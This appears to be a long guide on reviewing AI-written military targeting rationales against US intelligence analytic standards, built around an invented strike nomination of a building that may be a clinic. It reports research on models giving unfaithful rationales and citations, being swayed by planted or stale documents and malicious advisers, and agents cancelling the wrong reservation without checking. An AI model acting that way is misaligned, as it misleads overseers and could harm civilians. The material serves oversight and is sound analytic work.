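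Summaries also drop the details that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Although the prompt asked for accuracy, summaries by three of the models contained broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In report A, the equivalent would be changing "officers meet in the building" to "the militia uses the building".

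The last step is to look for reporting that contradicts the rationale, because Standard 6 requires products to acknowledge significant contrary information. Software can help find it. *ConflictScore* (2026) presents a measure of how language models handle conflicting evidence. The measure treats all documents as equally reliable, so it could flag that D contradicts the rationale, but a person would still have to decide how much weight to give D.

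### Two summary statements for Building 14

A tool could easily produce a source summary statement like this one, which is invented:

> This assessment draws on multiple sources, including human, signals and imagery reporting. The sources are reliable and consistent with one another.

No reader could use it to find the weak point in the case. It doesn't identify the reports that matter most, "reliable" covers a relative whom nobody has validated, and "consistent" holds only because D is missing. A better statement, with equally invented details, is longer but still fits in a paragraph:

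> The judgment rests mainly on B, an intercept from yesterday, and C, imagery from this morning. B places the commander's phone within 300 metres of the building but not in it, and nobody has identified the user. C shows vehicles and an antenna of unknown type. Only A connects the militia to the building itself, and A is nine days old and comes from an unvalidated second-hand source. D, a five-week-old public post, calls the building a clinic, and nothing in A, B or C rules that out. The file also records an earlier nomination, but its basis is unknown and may be the same source as A.

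This version shows that the most specific report is also the worst sourced, and that the two well-sourced reports don't mention the building's function. A reviewer might reasonably ask how these sources support "very likely".

If the rationale left out report D, the commander would see three reports supporting the same conclusion and would have no reason to ask about patients. The omission would be hard to defend on the grounds that a stray post isn't "significant" contrary information, because D is the only report that gives the building another use and the consequences of being wrong are very serious. The rationale would fail standard 6 on its text alone, whether or not the model had given D any weight.

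The reviewer would still want to know how D went missing. The stored input shows whether the model received it. If it did, the text can't show whether the model discounted D or wrote a smoother paragraph without it. In either case, the remedy is to send the rationale back and have someone find out what the building is.

A rationale that includes D still has to give a reason for the weight it assigns to D. "Social media post, low reliability" describes only a category of source. It is more useful to consider whether the writer was in a position to know. Someone who reports on road closures in the district may well pass the building every day. The post could also be deceptive, since a militia could spread the story of a clinic to protect a command post. But a rationale that raises this possibility should cite some evidence for it, because otherwise the same argument could be used to dismiss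 any report of a clinic.

### Whether models weigh sources as they describe them

A rationale can pass all four steps even if its accurate source descriptors had no effect on the rating. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is a practical risk and that it varies greatly between models.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios. In the central test, two sources contradicted each other. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. They also changed the timing of the reported events. Here are the results for six of the models.

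| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Shift when the records were swapped (points) | Shift when event timing changed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

All six models identified the better record almost perfectly, yet the swap moved their choices by between zero and 100 points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues don't set a correct answer for these choices, but a simple calculation gives one. If the two accounts were equally probable beforehand and past accuracy predicts future accuracy, a source that is right half the time adds no information. The other source's account then has a probability of 7/8, or 87.5 percent, which falls in ODNI's range for "very likely".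 A model forced to choose should therefore always side with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did. In a rationale by Qwen3.8-27B, a descriptor about a source's track record would have cited something that did not affect the choice, at least in this setup.

The wording of the input can change this. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about the sources in plain prose, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 to 26 points in one mid-sized model and from 5 to 14 in another. Organizing the facts as a ledger and adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence brought both to about 65 points. These changes made little difference in a smaller model. All three models came from the same family, so the result may not carry over to a targeting tool, but a unit can easily try the approach by putting full descriptors and a weighting rule in the tool's standing instructions.

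A model's answers about credibility aren't a safe guide to its choices either. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on conflicts between invented facts. Most of the models favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer was the opposite of the preference the models showed when resolving conflicts. Repeating a claim from the same social media user made every model favor it over a government source's claim.

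The evidence on repetition is mixed. In one of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, repeating a report moved choices by only 2 points, while a second report with a separate origin moved them by 59, so that model responded to independent evidence, as it should. Schuster and colleagues worked with older models and measured the probability of an answer letter, which may explain the difference. For Building 14, the earlier nomination and report A may both come from the same relative, in which case the tag and the report would be one source that looks like two.

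Earlier models did not reliably follow instructions to ignore bad sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models a single untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and a question that it answered. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources and abstain if unsure. Every model still gave the document's answer more than 35 percent of the time, although all could correctly rank the sources by quality. Models that reason at length before answering did better, so current tools may well do better too.

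Outdated sources can also mislead a model. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed. GPT-5.5 answered most of the medical questions correctly by itself, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers. In a test on 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Four open models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt included the date the document had stopped applying, the two larger models gave the current answer in 47 to 50 of the 50 cases.

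This matters for how a unit describes report A. Describing it as "nine days old" may have little effect on the model, and perhaps not much on a tired reader. "Command posts in this district usually move within a week, so treat A as expired" would probably have more effect. Medical guidance has an official withdrawal date, but a militia doesn't announce when it moves, so an analyst has to estimate when the report expires and label that as an estimate.

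The most discouraging results concern deception. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put six models in a simulated workplace chat where four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for its sample. When the researchers showed the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models usually caught the more obvious impossibilities. In the chat, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74 percent as much as valid ones did. Models that questioned a figure in their reasoning usually still endorsed its source. When given a checklist naming the exact faults, the models that gave less weight to the impossible statistics also gave less to the valid ones.

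The same gap appears with dishonest advisers. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that a malicious adviser swayed six frontier models in three simulated tasks, even though the models could assess the adviser's intentions when asked. A sentence such as "the possibility of deception was considered" in a rationale is therefore weak evidence that the possibility affected the rating.

Planted information also becomes more persuasive when software rewrites it. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial products that condense conversations into stored "facts". Both turned a planted, casual remark into a flat statement every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Models acting on the stored claim reacted mainly to how confident it sounded. The word "probably" sharply reduced their reliance on a false claim, but for most models "reportedly" did not. Intelligence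 reports often use "reportedly" for second-hand claims like the one in report A. Having a second, independent record to check against did help. That record was always correct in Kwon's tests, which no unit can count on, but for Building 14 a current list of medical facilities would be a good first check.

### "Resting mainly on B and C"

The better summary statement begins with the claim that the judgment is based mainly on B and C. In a model-written rationale, that claim is a *testable statement*, a sentence that implies how the recommendation would change if an input changed.

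If the judgment rests mainly on B and C, deleting A should barely change how often the tool answers "very likely", while deleting both B and C should change it a lot. Deleting only one of B and C is harder to interpret, because either might be enough to support the rating on its own. A tester can also edit a descriptor. If the accuracy of the intercept in B is changed from 300 metres to three kilometres, the phone becomes nearly worthless as evidence and the rating should fall.

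The poor summary statement implies none of this. "Multiple sources" remains true whatever happens to the rating, so no result could contradict it. A tester can check claims in the longer version by removing a source and running the model again, which is a good reason to require that version even from a tool whose account of its own reasons may be wrong.

### What an accurate citation leaves open

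*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correctness and faithfulness for single citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped produce the statement. A model might answer from its training, then find a matching passage and cite it.

To detect this, the researchers planted words from a model's answer in other documents and checked whether its citations moved there. They concluded that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful. That figure comes from one model and is probably somewhat too high. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the raw rates of 79 to 90 percent were an artifact,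 because the model cited those passages even without the planted words.

In a cleaner version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan took four words from the model's answer and added them to a passage it had retrieved but not cited. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15 percent of the citations moved to that passage, even though the passage that supported the answer was still available. On a set based on other web pages, about 3 percent moved. In one case, a model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film, then cited the plot of a cartoon episode that didn't mention him. The models were small, and training them further with rewards for correct answers did not improve their citations.

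A reviewer would catch the cartoon citation in the form check because the passage doesn't support the claim. On Building 14, reports B and C support what the rationale attributes to them, so their citations would pass even if deleting both would not have changed the rating.

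## Checking that facts, assumptions and judgments are kept apart

Reports B and C support the sentences that cite them, but neither calls Building 14 a command post. That conclusion came from the tool. Under standard 3 of ICD 203, a reader should be able to tell which sentences in a product come from the reports, which the writer assumed and which the writer concluded. A reviewer can check much of this by hand.

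### What standard 3 requires

ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and says they affect how analysts interpret the underlying information. A judgment may rest on both assumptions and information. The directive does not define underlying information, which is easy to mistake for established fact. Report B presumably refers to "the commander's phone" because someone at the collecting unit matched a number to a name. The targeting cell receives this as information, but it began as someone else's judgment, so the careful wording is "report B attributes the phone to the commander".

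Analysts should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of the argument, meaning that the judgment changes if the assumption is false, or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should then explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment. They don't have to state every assumption, such as that a satellite photographed the right town.

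### McMahon's criteria for a generative tool

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative tool would have to do for an analyst to rely on it and still meet standards 3 and 4. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. It also includes his proposed amendment on who is responsible for the analysis.

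In his main example, a surveillance team following a suspected spy records that the subject drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A tool that summarizes this as "drove evasively" replaces three observations with an interpretation. Readers can't recover the observations from the summary, so they can't consider whether the driver was lost or drunk.

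McMahon would have the tool give the observations, quoting any wording it takes from the report. It could then add that such driving may indicate counter-surveillance and cite a source that describes the practice, so that the analyst can check whether that source is reliable and fits the case. The analyst must also be able to open every source document and recreate the finding. The tool's assumptions have to stay consistent through a project but change when new information arrives. In his example, a later report establishes that somebody else was driving the car, and the tool should then revise its findings. Report B raises the same problem, with a phone instead of a car.

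McMahon set criteria for standards 3 and 4, which he picked because they seemed to suit a basic test with a simple tool and sample data. He recommended such an experiment but did not run it. To keep the criteria simple, he left out two duties in standard 3, explaining what follows if an assumption is wrong and identifying indicators. In a footnote, he did require the tool to identify its linchpin assumptions.

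He says a judgment should be plausible and fit the evidence and assumptions, but an unfaithful rationale can meet both conditions. He also wants agencies to adopt the explainability standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which requires an explanation to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. That amounts to faithfulness, but he gives no procedure for checking it.

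### Labelling the Building 14 rationale

The reviewer numbers the sentences of the rationale and labels each one as information, assumption or judgment. These are the most important sentences, all invented for illustration.

| Sentence (invented) | Label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building 14 is very likely a militia command post. | Judgment | The tool |
| 2. An intercept from yesterday places the commander's phone within 300 metres. | Information | Report B |
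| 3. Imagery from this morning shows vehicles and an antenna. | Information | Report C |
| 4. The commander's presence and the antenna are consistent with a command post. | Unclear | The antenna is in C, but the commander's presence is in no report |
| 5. This assumes that the commander was carrying the phone; if he was not, the judgment would fall to about even odds. | Assumption | The tool |

Sentence 4 needs the closest look because the noun phrase "the commander's presence" makes the presence sound settled, although no earlier sentence settled it. Phrases like this are worth looking for. "The militia's antenna" would be another example.

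Getting from "phone within 300 metres" to "commander present" takes two assumptions, and sentence 5 states only the first, that the commander was carrying the phone. Even if he was, nothing places him in Building 14. The rationale leaves out the assumption that he was there, which is at least as weak as the first. A reviewer may well miss this after seeing that the first assumption is properly labelled.

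In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the missing piece is called a *warrant*. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim et al., 2026) describes it as the often unstated rule that makes evidence relevant to a claim. In the paper's example, a city debates protected bike lanes. The evidence is that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces crash risk. Someone can accept the evidence and dispute the warrant. Likewise, the reviewer can accept everything in report B and still doubt that a commander near a building is inside it, or that a commander inside it is commanding from it, since he may have gone there to see a doctor.

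The reviewer can now draft the linchpin statement that standard 3 calls for, again with invented details:

> ASSUMPTION: The commander had the phone with him and was inside Building 14. No report places him or the phone in the building.
> IF WRONG: Report B no longer connects the militia to this building, and the judgment falls from "very likely" to "roughly even chance".
> INDICATORS: A phone position accurate to a single building would confirm or refute the assumption. Patients arriving at the building would make the judgment less likely, wherever the phone was.

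Labels on separate lines help the caveat survive when other software processes the rationale. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), models condensed notes containing the same claim and caveat, with the caveat written either as a labelled field or as an aside in brackets. When one model had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it stored the claim as unqualified fact 28 percent of the time if the caveat was an aside and 11 percent if it was a field. Making the aside longer didn't help.

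A tool can also fill the gap with an empty assumption. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* that any argument becomes logically complete once someone adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. For Building 14, the equivalent would be "We assume that a commander's phone near a building with an antenna indicates a command post". This would be correctly labelled as an assumption, but it only repeats the inference. A useful assumption is one that a collector could check and find to be false.

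### How well models separate facts from inference

A model told to stick to the evidence may still make claims that the evidence doesn't support. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) split six model-written reports on phone contents into 612 claims and compared them with evidence that people had reviewed. The evidence supported 424 claims and failed to support 163. It contradicted only four, so a reviewer checking only for contradictions would have missed nearly all the faulty claims. One phone contained nothing reportable, but the models still produced findings about it.

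Requiring quotations does not ensure correct judgments. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) gave four models public company records and asked them to answer questions with exact quotations. Even among answers whose quotations all appeared word for word in the records, only 49 to 73 percent were correct, depending on the model. In the terms of standard 3, the information was accurate, but the judgment drawn from it was often wrong.

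*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of models that inferred mental health from young people's online conversations, found that the models' reasoning often turned an observed event into a stronger psychological claim. The study suggests sorting a system's output into what it observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished. "Unestablished" would be a good extra label for a targeting cell. The commander's presence in Building 14 should carry that label until a named person decides to assume it.

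Models also have some trouble separating a claim from the person who made it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believed X. The right answer was always yes. Depending on the verb, accuracy ranged from 50 points higher when X was true to 14 points higher when X was false. In report A, the information is that a relative said something, so a model should report it the same way whether or not the relative's story sounds true.

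### Missing and false premises

Models are fairly good at finding unstated premises when asked to. Ryu and colleagues asked models to list all of an argument's premises, stated and unstated, so that together they implied the conclusion. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting succeeded in 80.8 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in 60.8 percent. When a logic program checked each attempt and sent failures back to the model, the lists always implied the conclusion. In the finished collection of 3,175 arguments, about 41 percent of the premises were implicit, which gives some idea of how much an ordinary argument leaves out.

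Unprompted, models do much worse, particularly when a premise is missing. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, books, products and the like, each with one planted flaw. The models flagged about half of the flaws on average, and GPT-5.5 flagged 59.6 percent. They caught 76.8 percent of the requests that relied on unavailable information, but only 10 percent of those that left out something the answer depended on. Their false alarm rate on 400 sound requests was only 0.55 percent. The 10 percent partly reflects ordinary helpfulness, since recommending a film to someone with vague wishes is hardly a serious mistake. Still, a missing premise is the relevant kind of flaw for Building 14, where no report establishes or contradicts the commander's presence.

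*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the phone. A user asks a model to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", implying there is only one. Two reservations match, and the researchers varied how much of this the search results revealed. When the results displayed one reservation and a count of two, 36 earlier models cancelled the visible one in 54 percent of runs. The three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record every time and never cancelled. But when nothing in the results hinted at a second record, these three cancelled in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

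A better model would not have done better there. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing a model can read differs between two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks a question. Reports B and C would look the same whether the commander was in Building 14 or across the road. The remedy is to state this limit where the model will take it into account. The newest models' cancellation rates fell to between 3 and 14 percent when the search results included a note that other reservations might match, but stayed at 38 to 81 percent when the same warning was in the search tool's description. So the text of report B should include "this position does not identify a building", and a general remark in the tool's documentation is a poor substitute.

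Stating an assumption to the model can backfire. When the user added "there is only one", models that normally acted on a single match went ahead with a cancellation more often, in 78 percent of runs instead of 65, although the count on the screen showed that this was false. But when a user wrongly called a folder or a similar record empty, models became more careful, and acted in 28 percent of runs instead of 67. The models apparently checked claims about the record in front of them but accepted claims about records they hadn't opened. A unit that puts "the commander always carries his phone" in the tool's standing instructions invites the model to accept that assumption without checking it.

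Models vary widely in how often they reject plainly false premises. Early in 2026, Arena, a site that compares AI models, reported results on 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary. The 88 model configurations tested clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, and GPT-5.4 reached 48 percent. Extra reasoning often made the results worse, whereas in the reservation tests it made one open model far more likely to open the second record. This is plausibly because only the reservation tests had something to look up.

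A standing instruction to "challenge every assumption" may lead a model to contest sound premises as well as false ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested a similar instruction on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model. The model contested none of the false premises by default, but with the instruction it contested 74 percent of them and 57 percent of the sound ones. A current model would presumably be more selective, but a long list of assumptions in a rationale may only mean that the model was told to list them.

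### Why a hidden cue counts as an unstated assumption

Suppose the tag "previously nominated" did raise the rating on Building 14. The tag counts as evidence only if the reader accepts something like "whoever nominated this building before had good grounds". Nobody wrote that sentence, and the model may not have computed anything like it, but it fits ODNI's description of an assumption. It supports the conclusion and affects how a reader interprets the other information, since an antenna seems more military on a building that somebody already wanted to strike. If the rating would be lower without the tag, the assumption is a linchpin and the product should state it. An unfaithful rationale that omits a decisive cue therefore breaches standard 3, even if every sentence in it is true and correctly labelled.

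A model that relies on the tag is making an assumption, because the tag records somebody's earlier opinion, and relying on an opinion means supposing that it was worth something. Some other hidden cues affect a judgment without serving as premises, just as a judge who gives harsher sentences before lunch hasn't assumed anything about lunch. For example, if the order of the reports in the file affects the model's judgment, it would be a stretch to say that the model assumed the first report was the most reliable. The directive's general demand for objectivity covers such cases better.

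Standard 3 should cover unwritten assumptions, though a stricter reader might apply it only to the argument on the page, which doesn't use the tag. In the Iraq estimate, the analysts' presumption of an active weapons program did its damage without appearing as a premise. Under the stricter reading, that failure would not violate the standard.

The reviewer can't see the breach on the page, however, because whether an assumption is a linchpin depends on what would happen to the judgment without it. Labelling exposed the missing step in sentence 4 because that gap is in the written argument, but the tag leaves no such gap. The reviewer may notice that the rating looks too high once the linchpin statement is written out honestly. The tag may have raised it, or the tool may overrate phone intercepts, or everything. The reviewer can report that the stated support falls short of "very likely",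 but should not name the tag as the cause.

### The "if wrong" sentence

Sentence 5 of the rationale, "If he was not, the judgment would fall to about even odds", specifies which input to change, which way the rating should move and roughly how far. The claim that the judgment "rests mainly on B and C" is much less useful for testing because it doesn't specify what rating to expect when a report is removed. This makes the "if wrong" sentence the most useful of the testable statements that the directive asks analysts to write.

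When a rationale states an assumption separately, a reviewer can check how the rating depends on it before anyone runs the model again. Suppose a rationale rates a building "very likely" to be a command post, which ODNI ties to a probability of at least 80 percent, and assumes that a commander had a particular phone. Suppose also that the building is 90 percent likely to be a command post if he had the phone and 50 percent likely if he didn't. For the overall probability to reach 80 percent, the chance that he had the phone must be at least 75 percent, since three quarters of 90 plus one quarter of 50 is 80. Nobody identified the phone's user, so the reviewer can reasonably ask what supports the 75 percent. If "very likely" holds only on the assumption that he had the phone, the reader also needs the lower, unconditional rating.

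The sentence can be good tradecraft and still describe the tool falsely. A sensible analyst would drop to even odds on learning that the driver had the phone, but the tool might stay at "very likely". A re-run test could reveal this. Even if the tool's rating fell to even odds, the tag could still be raising it both before and after the change.

For the same reason, a reviewer who rewrites the linchpin statement should keep the tool's original sentence on file. The new version is the reviewer's judgment about what would follow, so testing the model against it would not show whether the model's account was accurate. A unit that specifies what its tool must produce should restore the duty that McMahon set aside and require the "if wrong" line to give a new rating in ODNI's terms, because a tester has nothing to count if the line says only that "the judgment would be weaker."

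## Checking the stated likelihood and confidence

In sentence 5 of the Building 14 rationale, the rating falls to "about even odds" if the commander did not have his phone. ICD 203 does not permit that phrase, because Standard 2 has a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. It also has a separate rule for confidence in the evidence and logic. A reviewer can check the wording against both in a minute or two. Checking whether events rated "very likely" happen as often as they should takes far longer and requires records that few organizations keep.

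### The seven bands and the rule on confidence

ODNI provides two sets of terms for the same seven ranges of probability.

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
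| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must use one of these sets. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the two, and a product that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same probability. Since the Building 14 rationale uses "very likely", its "about even odds" should become "roughly even chance". Neighboring bands share their end points, so an estimate of exactly 80 percent could be either "likely" or "very likely". No band reaches 0 or 100 percent.

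Using a likelihood word from outside the table, such as "could", is a worse fault. "Building 14 could be a command post" could be said of nearly every building in the town, and no later discovery could show it to be wrong. Under standard 8, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of error. ODNI also notes there that clear wording lets people assess accuracy afterwards.

A product that gives a confidence level, such as "high confidence", must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Suppose the summary line above the rationale, which is invented, reads:

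> High confidence that Building 14 is very likely a militia command post.

A hurried reader could easily add the two phrases together and come away thinking the matter was almost certain. Splitting the sentence satisfies the ban but not the rest of standard 2. Products should also note what causes the uncertainty, such as the age and amount of the information or gaps in knowledge, and explain how it affects the judgment. Like standard 3, standard 2 also asks for indicators where appropriate. An invented version that does all this:

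> Building 14 is very likely (80 to 95 percent) a militia command post. Confidence in this judgment is low because the only report connecting the militia to the building is second-hand and nine days old. No report places the commander inside, and a public post calls the building a clinic. If he was elsewhere, the likelihood falls to a roughly even chance. A phone position accurate to a single building would reduce the uncertainty.

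ODNI lists what confidence may rest on, namely the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it does not define "high" or "low". On those grounds "high" is hard to defend here, although someone might argue for "moderate" because reports B and C are recent. The new version keeps "very likely", because deriving a likelihood from the evidence means weighing the command post against the clinic. But "very likely" now looks odd next to what follows it, a problem that was already there but wasn't visible in the one-line version.

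### Likelihood, confidence and consistency

A reader can confuse a language model's stated likelihood and confidence with its *consistency*, which is how often the model gives the same answer to the same input.

| Quantity | What it describes | Building 14 (invented) | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The building | Very likely | Evidence for or against a command post |
| Confidence | The evidence and reasoning | Low | A better source, even if it leaves the likelihood where it was |
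| Consistency | The model | "Very likely" in 47 of 50 runs | A new model version or different settings |

Likelihood and confidence are different. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows nothing about a building might also give a claim about it a 50 percent chance, but with almost no confidence. Consistency across runs is a third property. A model that answers "very likely" in 47 of 50 runs is consistent, but it would be just as consistent if it misread report B the same way every time.

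Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, measured versions of all three. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated probability estimates for events such as floods. For each list, a model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The researchers then scored, from 0 to 1, how well stronger terms matched higher values. GPT-5.4 always chose the same terms for the same inputs. It scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates varied, even when the prompt included the exact figures behind the list.

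The uncertainty result is probably a little harsh. Even in the most scattered lists, nearly all the estimates fell within about 14 points of the center, and a person might reasonably call them all "somewhat certain". When the researchers scored by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The gap between its scores is still large enough that a tool's accuracy on likelihood isn't a good reason for a unit to trust its confidence line.

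Engineers also use "confidence" for the model's internal probabilities, and a vendor may well offer them as a "confidence score". Suppose a model writes "Building 14 is very likely a command post", and it gave "very likely" a probability of 0.97 after "Building 14 is". The 0.97 is the probability that "very likely" comes next, not the probability that the building is a command post, because the model could just as easily give 0.97 to "roughly even chance".

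It also isn't confidence in ODNI's sense, because a reader can't trace it to the quality of the sources or the logic. It might rise without any added evidence if the file contains a second copy of report A or the "previously nominated" tag, or if the template's sample answers all say "very likely". Researchers also use "confidence" to mean consistency. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of the model's other answers to the same question that don't contradict that sentence.

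*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarizes a review that found a model's internal probabilities to be a more reliable guide than the confidence it states in words, which tends to be too high. A cell could therefore record these probabilities and recheck any "very likely" whose probability was only slightly higher than that of "likely". The probabilities belong in a technical annex, labeled as internal probabilities.

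### How people use probability words

The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent proposed a fixed scale for expressions of likelihood after a policy-maker could not tell what "serious possibility" meant in a 1951 National Intelligence Estimate. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces the scale, in which "almost certain" means 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" means 75 percent, give or take 12. In 1961, military planners put the odds of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at about 30 percent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favorable, although the general who wrote the phrase had meant "not too good".

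ODNI's bands tell the writer what each term means, but a reader may understand it differently. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the typical answers from a 2015 survey. The median answer for "likely" was 70 percent, well inside ODNI's band. But the median for "unlikely" was 20 percent, the bottom of ODNI's range of 20 to 45, and for "improbable", which ODNI treats as a synonym, it was 10 percent. So an analyst who follows the directive can call a 40 percent chance that Building 14 is a clinic "unlikely", and the commander may read it as 20 percent or less. Printing the percentages beside the term, as in the rewritten sentence, removes the ambiguity. Readers would probably welcome this too, since *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* notes that intelligence analysts like to express probability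 in words, while many people who use forecasts prefer numbers.

It also matters whether the probabilities are accurate. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they rate at 90 percent happen about 90 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The best evidence on intelligence analysts comes from Canada, where one assessment unit attached numbers to its forecasts for about six years. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts and found that 94 percent fell on the correct side of even odds. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy. A simple correction, which included raising forecasts of 75 percent to 90, cut the average calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic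 Intelligence*, again found good calibration and some underconfidence in forecasts the analysts had expressed in words.

Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite fault, overconfidence. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 58 percent of the time. About 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgment. They were also prone to false positives. Two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence significantly.

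The two results are compatible because the Canadian analysts wrote considered assessments on subjects they followed professionally, whereas Friedman's officials answered surveys from intuition, and many of them weren't analysts. A reviewer with four reports and ten minutes is probably more like Friedman's officials. The tendency toward false positives is worrying when the reviewer has to judge whether something is a command post.

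Telling everyone to be less certain would be a mistake. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes analytic training for warning against overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence, because a general warning may lower every estimate, including the sound ones. A standing instruction to the targeting tool to "avoid overconfidence" carries the same risk. The unit needs a record of outcomes to learn which way the tool errs before correcting it.

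*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) points out that most intelligence organizations have no such record of their own forecasts. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser) argues that US agencies could and should keep one. Agencies have resisted partly because scores might expose analysts to excessive criticism, but that is a weak reason not to score a language model.

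### How models use them

Models learned probability words from people and use them in similar but not identical ways. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that GPT-4 and people assigned different probabilities to 12 of 17 such words, though they nearly agreed on words for high certainty.

Petridis and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 models and 11 expressions. The models put the words in the right order, but gave most of them higher numbers than people do. For "possible", they averaged about 51 percent, compared with 37 for people. A reader who takes such a word in its ordinary sense will therefore tend to underestimate the probability the model attaches to it. If the tool writes that a clinic is "unlikely", that error adds to the gap between ODNI's meaning and the commander's.

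The researchers also tested whether models convert consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and in a separate request asked for the number that the word represents. On average, GPT-5.5's answer differed from the starting number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, missed by 26.8 points, slightly worse than the roughly 25 points it would have missed by if it had answered "50" every time. A unit that has to run a small model on its own hardware should do this test before trusting any of the model's ratings.

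All this concerns words in isolation, but in a rationale the word should also reflect how settled the model's answer is. Liu and Cohan examined this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They let each model use its own meanings, so "perhaps" could stand for near-certainty as long as the model used it that way consistently. Within one set of questions, a phrase stood for a fairly steady level of confidence, with average errors of 8 to 16 points, but across different sets the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points.

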